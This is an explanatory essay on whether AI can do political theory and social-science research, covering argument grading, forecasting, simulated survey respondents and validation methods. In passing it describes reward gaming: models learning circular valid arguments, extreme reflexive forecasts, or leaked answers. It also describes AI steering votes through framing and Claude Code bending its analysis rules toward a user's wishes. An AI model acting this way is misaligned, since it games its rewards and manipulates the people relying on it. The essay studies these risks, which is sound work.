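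Theorists also interpret texts. Anyone can check a quotation from Hobbes, but an interpretation is harder to check because it has to fit the rest of the book and the disputes he was writing about. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that models may invent material and that their training data can favour the Western canon over other traditions. Readers can catch an invented passage by searching the sources, but those who know only the Western canon won't notice when other traditions are missing.

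A few works change what people notice in politics. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman pointed out that members of a declining organisation can either leave or complain, and that making it easier to leave may weaken the complaints. Scholars judge such a work mostly by what it helps them explain, and that can take decades to become clear.

### Fitting principles to cases

Political theorists commonly use a method that Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls started from considered judgments about cases, such as the judgment that racial discrimination is unjust, which people make with confidence and without being frightened or standing to gain. A theorist looks for principles that would explain these judgments and, where they conflict, revises either the principles or the judgments until they fit together.

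Suppose a theorist believes that every vote should count equally. In 2021 a party of Germany's Danish minority won a seat in the national parliament with 0.1% of the vote, because German law exempts such parties from the usual 5% threshold. The Free Voters won 2.4% and got no seats. If the exemption also seems fair to the theorist, they have a conflict to resolve. They could condemn the exemption, amend the principle to protect national minorities, or propose abolishing the threshold, which would give both parties seats but probably fragment the parliament.

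A program could confirm that each of these positions is consistent, but it could not choose between them on that basis. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that there may be no single correct way to extend moral concepts to new cases, such as medical experiments on pigs. People may still care that an AI does it their way. Teaching ethics to an AI could then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

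The method also needs judgments that are stable enough to reason from. If a model's verdict on the Danish party depends on which party the user supports, that verdict is not a considered judgment, and the method can't use it.

### Concepts that people keep contesting

Some disagreements may persist however carefully people reason. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) illustrates this with an imaginary championship. Teams play a bowling game in different styles, some relying on speed and others on direction or swerve. There are no points or judges, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. Each team's supporters therefore call their own team the champions and try to convince everyone else that its style is the right way to play.

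Gallie thought that democracy, art and social justice work in much the same way. People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank differently, and what counts as the achievement changes with circumstances. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word.

Gallie adds two conditions to answer the possible objection that the sides are just using one word for different things. All sides must trace their use of the word to a shared model, as many democratic movements do to the French Revolution, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what they all admire.

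Gallie lists three things people may chiefly mean by democracy: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, citizens' equal chance of reaching political office, and continuous participation in public life. The French list reform put more women on councils, which serves equal access to office. It also led more people to spoil their ballots, which looks bad for participation. Supporters and critics of the reform can both claim to be defending democracy, and more data on turnout would not settle which side is right.

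A model trained on an answer key for the question "Which system is more democratic?" would learn one side's ranking of these aims. But Gallie also held that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain these disputes. Some of those arguments can therefore be better than others, and a model could learn to tell which. Gallie's last condition also suggests that if theorists on every side drafted their work with the same model, the rivalry that keeps the concept useful could weaken.

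### Checking an argument step by step

A short argument about Britain's 2024 election shows how much of political theory a machine could check.

| Step | Claim | What a machine could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A voting rule is unjust if it gives some citizens' votes less influence than others' without good reason. | Whether the principle conflicts with other stated principles or judgments |
| 2 | Reform UK won 14% of the vote and 5 seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 12% and 72 seats. | The figures, against the official results |
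| 3 | Plurality voting therefore gave Reform UK's voters less influence. | The amount of influence, once someone has defined it |
| 4 | There is no good reason for the difference. | Factual claims about possible reasons, but not their weight |
| 5 | Plurality voting is therefore unjust. | Whether this follows from steps 1, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Britain should therefore adopt proportional representation. | Whether this follows from step 5 |

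Step 5 follows from the earlier steps, but step 6 does not, because proportional representation might be unjust too, or some third system might be better. A logic program could find this gap by describing a situation in which step 5 is true and step 6 is false.

Step 3 is harder. If influence means seats won per vote, Reform UK's voters clearly had less of it. If it means the chance of casting the deciding vote, it depends on how close the contest was in each constituency, so a Reform UK voter in a close contest had more influence than a Liberal Democrat in a safe seat. If the argument relies on one meaning in step 1 and the other in step 3, someone translating it into Lean could easily use the same symbol for both, and Lean would then accept a faulty argument.

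Validity is also easy to achieve without saying anything useful. "Britain should adopt whatever system is just, proportional representation is the just system, so Britain should adopt it" is valid. A model rewarded only for validity could learn to write arguments like this, which assume nearly everything in dispute.

### The sceptical view

Political theory has no problems like those AI has done best on in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians agree on what an Erdős problem means and what would solve it.

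Even the best candidates in political science lack one of these features. We can state the paradox of voting precisely: why do people vote when it takes effort and a single vote almost never changes the result? But no answer seems likely to satisfy everyone. The finding that democracies rarely fight each other is less firm than it looks, because it depends on how we define democracy and war. A common dataset requires 1,000 battle deaths for a war, but its creators could have chosen a different cutoff. In political theory, people often dispute the terms of the question as well as the answer.

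The sceptic concludes that training can reward a model only for winning approval. Whoever grades an essay on justice has views about justice, and the model will learn to write what such graders like. Experts can make better graders than the public, but a model trained on their grades is still rewarded for winning approval.

On this view, AI will contribute most where theory depends on something checkable. It could find patterns in large datasets that existing theories can't explain, and search formal models for unexpected outcomes. It is least likely to produce a new way of seeing politics, as Hirschman did, because it works with ideas already in its training text.

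That last claim is probably too strong. The Erdős counterexample used algebraic number theory, which few specialists in that kind of geometry knew well. Hirschman also combined ideas from separate fields, joining economists' work on customers who leave with political scientists' work on citizens who protest. But he had to notice that the two belonged together when nobody had posed the problem, whereas the OpenAI model had a precise question that mathematicians had been asking for 80 years.

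### The optimistic view

Optimists reply that graders don't need to know which theory of justice is true. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most overall welfare. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about sacrificing one person to save several, or that it gives no clear guidance when the amounts of welfare are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the objection about sacrifice is more central, and that the one about infinity loses nearly all its force if Alice limits the theory to finite cases.

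Graders can make fine distinctions. The experts gave almost no credit to the critique that found an "ought" in the premise describing Aunt Dahlia's belief about Bertie. Another critique located the moral claim in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the same three experts rated it between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques use similar words and reach the same verdict, so the experts were not just rewarding a conclusion they liked.

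In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that because recognising good philosophy is easier than writing it, philosophers could train models that reason somewhat better than they do. Those models could then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

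The plan could fail if the initial graders share a blind spot, because every later generation might inherit it. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the best possible follower of Kant and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well. Better reasoning would then make both positions more sophisticated without bringing them closer together.

The post also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would find out which AI did best on checkable questions, then trust that AI's answers to questions that can't be checked. This might identify careless habits of reasoning. However, two AIs could be equally accurate about physics and still weigh liberty and equality differently, and the test would give no reason to prefer either.

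A grader who judges arguments one at a time can also miss what a theory leaves out. In 1989 Susan Moller Okin criticised Rawls for largely assuming that family life was just, when much of women's disadvantage began there. A grader could have approved each of Rawls's arguments without noticing the omission.

### How well can people evaluate conceptual work?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith defines conceptual research as research that people have to evaluate by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or formal method can settle the matter in time. This includes philosophy and some political debates. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it.

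Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, since disagreements last much longer than in the natural sciences. But philosophers often agree about which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. Researchers could use this agreement to test whether AI helps people judge arguments. They could write arguments with subtle mistakes, find readers who miss them, and see whether those readers do better with an AI's help. This would be a good test of whether people can find errors, but it would show little about whether anyone can recognise an important new idea.

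A commenter in the discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. Two measurements of how quickly cells reabsorb a neurotransmitter might differ tenfold because one of them measures something else, so companies that want AI scientists will have to train models to notice such confusions. Carlsmith agrees about the incentive but replies that biologists can test the proposed explanation with further experiments. Political theorists could benefit from the same skill, for example when an argument treats turnout as a measure of participation, but they often can't run an experiment to confirm that they have found a confusion.

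The commenter also points out that a reader can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something specific, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that the same difficulty arises when people ask an AI for better designs in other fields. That is true, but engineers can at least measure whether a new design is an improvement. A reader in 1971 who had asked whether Rawls's theory left anything out could not have checked a reassuring answer by measurement.

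### Could philosophy fall behind?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, has worried about this since at least *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compares AI's attempts at philosophy with the deformed hands that image generators used to draw. Hands were hard partly because good training examples were scarce. Developers can take more photographs of hands, and anyone can spot one with six fingers. Good philosophy is also scarce, but nobody can quickly produce more of it or easily tell whether a model is improving.

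AI could therefore advance much faster in science and technology than in philosophy, leaving people with powerful new tools and little wisdom about how to use them. Dai also fears that AI could slow philosophy down by becoming better at persuading people of bad ideas than at finding good ones. The evidence so far partly supports this worry. AI has proved famous theorems, while METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

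One commenter replied to Dai that models might learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback, and that people would notice incompetent AI philosophers and refuse to rely on them. Dai answered that the uncertainty itself leaves room for serious risk. The commenter seems too optimistic that people would notice. An engineer learns that a bridge design was bad when the bridge fails, but a government can follow a bad theory of justice for generations without any comparable signal.

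The philosopher Timothy Williamson's views give a better reason for hope. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* explains that Williamson considers philosophy a science, though not a natural one, and much less unusual than many philosophers think. If he is right, methods that automate other sciences may work for philosophy too. Dai has suggested that philosophy could speed up more than science because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. But producing arguments faster helps only if people can tell which ones to keep. Dai notes that philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions, and AI could produce far more arguments than anyone has time to read.

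### Does good writing pass for good theory?

The best-known early experiment tested whether a model could imitate a philosopher. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed people Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%.

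In the experiment, GPT-3 could often sound like Dennett in a short answer, but an answer can sound like him and still make a bad argument. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, therefore goes further than the experiment when it takes such work to suggest that models can write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers.

Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on moral dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. Participants found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, so clear, considerate prose could raise all four, including the one for correctness, even if the reasoning were worse.

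More recent tests look at the arguments themselves. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), models defended their answers to 200 dilemmas. Two LLM judges then used the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria to check whether the premises were acceptable, relevant, and good enough grounds for the conclusion. Most models hardly ever failed. The judges agreed on 89.6% of 3,389 defences, and people settled the other 352.

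This comes closer to measuring quality, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If two judges each passed 95% of arguments at random, they would agree about 90% of the time. It is also unclear who has to find the premises acceptable. Political opponents often reject each other's premises. An LLM judge may accept a premise because it is common in the text it and the other model learned from.

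Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, separate quality from persuasiveness more directly. They had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments on logic, on rhetoric and on dialectic, which concerns how well an argument contributes to a discussion. They then used the comparisons to estimate a strength s for each argument, so that

P(argument i beats argument j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

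Some of the models matched human judgments about equally well but agreed only weakly with one another, so they were probably measuring different aspects of quality. Separate scores can also show when an argument does well on rhetoric but badly on logic.

However, the formula puts all arguments on one scale. Suppose half the judges strongly prefer an argument from liberty to one from equality, and the other half strongly prefer the reverse. Both arguments get the same score, although no judge considers them equally good. For a contested concept, that tie would hide the disagreement a theorist most needs to understand.

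Expert ratings, such as those in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, are better evidence of quality, but a model's score can still depend on how the test is set up. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 747 critiques from that dataset to test models before and after further training. One Qwen model reached the length limit before it finished reasoning in most of its answers, so the researchers quadrupled the limit and tested it on fewer critiques. Under the original limit, a poor score could have reflected the lack of space more than the model's philosophical ability.

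None of these tests measures whether other theorists find a sustained piece of political theory by a model useful. Some academics already use AI in their work. Clay and Ontiveros argue that its effect on philosophy could be comparable to that of writing. The philosopher Dan Kaufman observes in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) that many colleagues sympathise with those who embrace AI, but he does not share their enthusiasm.

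### The procedural view

On the procedural view, even if AI became better at political theory than any person, its conclusions would not settle how people should live together, because a political principle needs the endorsement of those who live under it. The philosopher David Estlund asks would-be experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a reasoned discussion. On this view, a brilliant human theorist has no more right than an AI to impose a theory of justice on everyone else.

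Carlsmith similarly asks whose version of philosophy an AI should follow. If people differ in how they would revise their values after reflection, an AI that reasons exactly as one group would want may reach conclusions that another group would reject.

One objection to the procedural view is that people can endorse injustice. The American states ratified the US Constitution, which protected slavery, through conventions that excluded nearly all women and enslaved people. Habermas avoids this problem by asking what everyone affected could accept. But someone then has to work out what they could accept, and that takes the kind of competence that the procedural view was supposed to show is not enough.

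The view is more convincing about who should have the authority to adopt a political proposal than about who can write one. James Madison drafted much of the plan that the Constitutional Convention started from, but it had no legal force until others had debated, changed and ratified it. An AI could write a draft on the same terms. It could also help people understand a proposal, find its weaknesses and suggest alternatives.

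This requires the endorsement to be the people's own. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that can predict how a person's answer will change with the way it presents a question. Such an AI could largely decide a vote on a draft constitution by choosing how to present it, even if every sentence it wrote were true. A country could reduce this risk by having opponents of the draft present it too, with their own AI systems if they wish, and then checking whether people still support it.

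## Can forecasts and simulations supply the missing ground truth?

Nobody can mark a draft constitution right or wrong, but its supporters usually make predictions about it, and some of those turn out to be false. If they predict that proportional representation (PR) will raise turnout, the next elections test that prediction. This suggests a way around the missing ground truth. A theory about society implies forecasts, and developers can score these against events to test or train a model. Where events are too slow or too few, researchers can ask models to predict the results of experiments, or replace survey respondents with simulated ones.

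### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64.

If the true chance of the event is p, the average score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't affect the second term, so the best strategy is to report p honestly. Exaggerated confidence may impress a human rater, but it makes the score worse on average.

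The negative of the Brier score can serve as a verifiable reward. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an AI agent searches for evidence about a question that is still open, states a probability and receives its reward once the outcome is known. Its predictions generally improved over eight days of training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several scoring rules as rewards, and every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model on 965 new questions.

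When a model must name the outcome itself, such as who will win an election, the Brier score gives little reward for a correct answer made with low confidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains that this leaves little incentive to attempt hard questions. Adding a separate reward for correct answers improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy without worsening its Brier score.

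### How good are AI forecasters?

Researchers usually compare AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark, and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events and require more judgment than extending a data series.

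The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment, the company behind the Superforecaster name, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems weren't competing against live forecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

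Live contests point to a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot.

Both people and AI are poor at forecasting AI itself. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that in the summer top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem during 2026. OpenAI then solved one, Navier-Stokes, and the forecast scored 0.90. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A good record on ordinary questions may not last when the subject starts to change in unfamiliar ways.

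### When the model already knows the outcome

Leakage occurs when a model has access to the outcome it is supposed to predict. A model trained on Bono and Brouard's study can "forecast" that turnout would fall in uncontested French races, but its perfect score would not measure its understanding of elections. Search tools create the same problem if they return pages written after the event.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends that researchers document when a model's training data ended and test the model on questions that were unresolved during training. Leaked outcomes can also spoil training, because a model that has memorized them can earn the reward without learning to forecast.

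### Predicting experiments

Experiments provide more questions to forecast than elections do, and faster answers. For the 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to the materials from 70 survey experiments. Across 476 treatment effects, the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. According to the summary on Stanford's *AI Forecasting* page, accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so leakage of published results into the training data can't explain the whole result.

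A correlation measures whether a model gets the order and relative spacing of the effects right, but not their absolute size. If three real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every forecast is three times too large. A campaigner choosing between messages may need only the order, but a government deciding whether a programme is worth its cost needs the size.

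Early models predicted the direction of effects better than their size. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. It also distorted the effect sizes. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a separate test on published field experiments, in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies about gender or outside Western countries.

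*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) directly tested how well models predict the size of effects. Newer models were given the plans that researchers had registered for their studies, without web access, and predicted 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, tested on the most recent 862 effects, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, which would be £530 for an income with a standard deviation of £10,000. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

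The answer key in this test is itself uncertain, because a trial's estimate differs from the true effect by chance. Vivalt corrected for this by subtracting the squared standard error from each squared forecast error:

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − SE²].

On the studies with known standard errors, GPT-6 Astra's adjusted error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for guessing the average. Most of the models also estimated their uncertainty well. Their 80% intervals contained the reported effect 75% to 83% of the time, except for the oldest model's, which contained it 65% of the time.

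This is strong evidence that current models can predict the size of many economic effects. However, Vivalt started with 14,103 possible questions, and most dropped out because no published result matched them closely enough. Studies with longer plans also tended to be easier to predict, so the models may do worse on a politician's vague proposal. Leakage remains possible, but the models still beat the average when Vivalt removed the papers they had predicted best.

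Vivalt asks what researchers gain from studies whose results are so predictable, and suggests concentrating on effects whose forecasts are uncertain. That seems sensible as long as researchers keep testing some of the confident forecasts, so that they would notice if the models stopped being accurate.

### Simulated respondents

Researchers can have a model play the respondents rather than ask it for an effect. They often give it a profile with each person's age, education and politics. This can work well when the model knows a lot about the person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a study that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched people's answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of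 their answers, for example, the agents would match about 68%. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a newer study, which found that such "digital twins" do not yet replicate the views of the people they imitate.

Simulations can also reproduce the direction of effects in group experiments. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated experiments on foreign-policy decisions with simulated groups. In one, the groups chose how to respond to an epidemic, with the options described as either lives saved or lives lost. In five of six comparisons, the effects went in the same direction as in human groups. But the human study dates from 2022 and the framing problem is a standard textbook example, so the model may have recognised the expected result.

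Simulated people tend to vary too little. Suppose 60% of older rural voters oppose a wind farm. A model that plays 100 of them separately might oppose it 95 times, because opposition is the most likely answer for each profile. The simulation would get the majority right but miss most of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues note that models often underrepresent social groups even when a profile describes them. A simulated German electorate could match the national result closely while misrepresenting the small Danish minority. It would then be least reliable for the voters affected by the exemption for minority parties.

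Training models on experimental data can help them predict human behavior. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 26% better. Training models to be helpful chatbots seems to have the opposite effect. A study using data from about 208,000 participants, reported in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, found that this training makes models worse at imitating people and that the problem grows with each model generation.

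*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that simulated answers can be realistic and still give the wrong treatment effects. Li and Ji used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error. Giving the models examples from similar respondents made their answers more realistic but most of their effect estimates less accurate.

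One problem was that the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between climate beliefs and action was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 in one model's simulated data. Newer models may do better, and Vivalt's good results suggest that asking a model directly to predict an effect may work better than simulating people one at a time.

A small human sample can correct some of these errors. Suppose a simulation of 10,000 voters predicts 60% support for a reform. For 500 real voters, the simulation predicts 62% support, but only 55% support it. Subtracting this seven-point error from the 60% prediction gives an estimate of 53%. Zhu and colleagues found that a correction of this kind sometimes improved on the human sample alone. In those cases, simulation can make a survey cheaper, but the ground truth still comes from the 500 people.

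### Predicting without knowing the cause

A model can forecast election turnout well without identifying its causes. Countries with proportional representation (PR) tend to have higher turnout, so including a country's electoral system can improve the model's forecast. The forecast would be just as accurate if a third factor, such as a habit of cooperation between parties, had produced both the system and the turnout. But in that case, if a country without that habit adopted PR on the model's advice, turnout might not rise.

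Asking what will happen if a country adopts PR doesn't solve this. Alexander's example is whether the American economy will be worse if the Democrats win. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, even if their victory does no harm. Alexander suggests that an AI could include enough other variables, such as the earlier state of the economy, to isolate the effect of the victory. That would work only if it included every important common cause of the victory and the later economy, and we can't check that by scoring ordinary forecasts.

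The Forecasting Research Institute is testing models' causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. They can't rerun events in a real country, and randomised trials are the closest substitute. Almost all the answers in Vivalt's test come from such trials, which makes the test more relevant to policy than most forecasting contests.

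### Policies and forecasts that change behaviour

A relationship that has predicted well for decades can stop holding when a government bases policy on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. People base their decisions partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the old data recorded.

Suppose unemployment follows the rule

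unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people expect 2% inflation and it turns out to be 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. A model trained on such surprises could learn that two more points of inflation cut unemployment by one point, and its forecasts would score well. But if the government then keeps inflation at 4%, workers and firms come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. A randomised trial in a few towns might not reveal this reversal.

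Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome, an effect called reflexivity. Suppose a widely trusted AI publishes a probability f that a bank will fail. A higher f leads more depositors to withdraw their money, so that the actual chance of failure is, say, 0.1 + 0.8f.

| Published forecast of failure | Resulting chance of failure | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
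| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it, but it gets the worst score of any forecast. A model trained on this reward would learn to announce that the bank was certain to survive or certain to fail, and the score doesn't reward survival over failure. Developers can avoid this in training by keeping forecasts secret until the event is over, but they can't do that when a forecast is meant to inform a public decision.

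### Theories that predict badly at first

In the essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a better theory can start out with worse predictions. His example is Copernicus's sun-centred theory of 1543, which he writes was less accurate than Ptolemy's older earth-centred one and no simpler. Historians often describe the two as about equally accurate, but even then a reward for accuracy would have given an AI model little reason to choose Copernicus's theory. Kepler's laws made the sun-centred theory much more accurate decades later, and astronomers did not measure the apparent shift of a star caused by the earth's motion until 1838.

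A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another planet but found none, because the theory itself needed replacing. Patel concludes that developers can't easily train models to make great conceptual breakthroughs, and that science needs researchers who stubbornly pursue different approaches for decades.

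By November 2026, Patel was more optimistic about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI will automate AI research. That research usually gives quick feedback, so the prediction doesn't explain how a model would learn to recognise a good theory when the evidence takes a century to arrive.

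The best reply to the Copernicus example is that short-run tests can eliminate bad theories even when they can't identify the best one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over nearly two decades and found that many did little better than chance, which is a good reason to distrust the theories they relied on. Similarly, the uncontested French races contradicted the claim that PR raises turnout everywhere. Copernicus's theory would have passed such a test, because its predictions were not drastically worse than Ptolemy's.

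Eliminating theories takes many events, though. Suppose one theory's Brier score is better than another's by 0.017, which was the superforecasters' lead in late 2025, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take about (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 300 independent questions. A forecaster of inflation or armed conflict can reach that number quickly, but countries don't change their constitutions often enough to provide that many questions.

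### Is the outcome just?

A model that predicted every effect of the French list reform would have an excellent Brier score, but no later event would settle whether the reform was fair.

Even ranking policies by forecast effect involves value judgments. Vivalt compares choosing the top 10% of effects by their average forecast with choosing them by their optimistic (90th percentile) forecast. Depending on the model, 21% to 40% of the choices change, so a government's willingness to take risks matters a lot. The comparison also treats a given gain in standard deviations as equally valuable for every outcome, from school attendance to income.

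A model could instead forecast whether people will approve of a reform in 50 years. The answer can be checked, but it is only a fact about future opinion. Someone who gave a 90% chance in early 1850 that the United States Congress would pass the Fugitive Slave Act would have scored 0.01. An accurate forecast that most voters would accept the law would have scored equally well, and neither score would have been evidence that the law was just.

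## How can work be validated when no outcome will settle it?

Even when no later event will settle whether a conclusion was right, other people can check how the researcher reached it. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, sets a useful standard for the process from dataset to paper. It should be principled, implemented, and documented, meaning that the researcher made reasonable decisions, actually carried them out, and recorded the work so that others can easily confirm this.

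Rainey gives the example of a paper that describes an assumption with a variance of 2. The software reads the 2 as a standard deviation, so the analysis runs with a variance of 4. Rainey considers errors like this nearly impossible for a person to detect, but thinks an AI model will almost always find them. Rainey is less confident in models' ability to make principled decisions, and suspects current models are not good at justifying the assumptions behind a causal claim.

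### Planting an effect or a flaw

Researchers can test an analysis against a known answer by building that answer into the data, as Allen and Peterson did with hospital mergers. To test an agent on electoral reform, a researcher could keep the real list of French towns but replace their turnout figures with simulated ones that jump by one percentage point at 3,500 inhabitants. One simulated dataset isn't enough, because even a flawless analysis could estimate a jump of 0.6 by chance. Across 100 datasets, about 95 of the agent's 95% confidence intervals should contain the planted effect. Some versions should have no jump, and others a fall, to check whether the agent favours the expected result.

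This catches implementation errors, such as a miscoded variable or standard errors that are too small. It can't show that the real comparison is principled, because the simulated towns contain only the complications the researcher thought of. If nobody remembers that mayors' salaries also change at 3,500, salaries will have no effect in the simulation and the agent will pass.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a study's design and see who notices. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a test that inserts realistic flaws into experiments from published machine-learning papers. To validate the flaws, human reviewers first choose the sounder of the original and altered designs. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential. This second step is necessary because a planted "flaw" may be a defensible choice. Political scientists could alter Eggers's design so that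 it compares towns that chose PR with towns that didn't, then see which reviewers object. This would test reviewers on the principled part of the standard, at least for flaws somebody already knows about.

### Changing only the wording

A framing-invariance test compares the estimates that a supporter of PR, an opponent and a neutral analyst get from the same data. Models sometimes change their answers even when the framing stays the same, so the researcher needs to measure how often that happens. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses paraphrases that keep the original framing as a baseline. When the wording favoured particular values, models changed their decisions 21 percentage points more often than they did under paraphrase. A more vivid narrative had no effect beyond the baseline. Without that baseline, a researcher could have mistaken ordinary instability for an effect of vividness.

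*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests ten models on political topics and separates contested terms from contested premises. Calling votes for losing candidates "wasted" uses a contested term but adds no information, so it should not change a model's estimate. Saying that proportional representation produces unstable governments adds a contested premise, and a model that takes it into account may be reasoning well.

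These tests catch unprincipled decisions that depend on the user's wishes, but they miss errors that stay the same under every wording. Economists have long had this problem when they ask people how much they would pay for something without a market price, such as a cleaner river. They can't look up the right answer, but they can check whether support for a programme falls as its cost rises. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies such tests to language models. The oldest models failed the most basic test. The newest passed every theoretical test that could be scored, but their valuations still differed. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgment. Models may also have learned the expected results from the literature that describes the tests.

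### Fixing the rules before the analysis

Researchers can decide what would count as support for a claim before they see the results, so that they can't choose a convenient standard afterward. For example, they might agree to conclude that PR raises turnout only if at least three quarters of the defensible analyses give a positive estimate and the typical estimate exceeds half a point. Whoever writes the rule should not know which answer the user wants. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code wrote its rules after reading an instruction to seek support, and those rules gave little protection.

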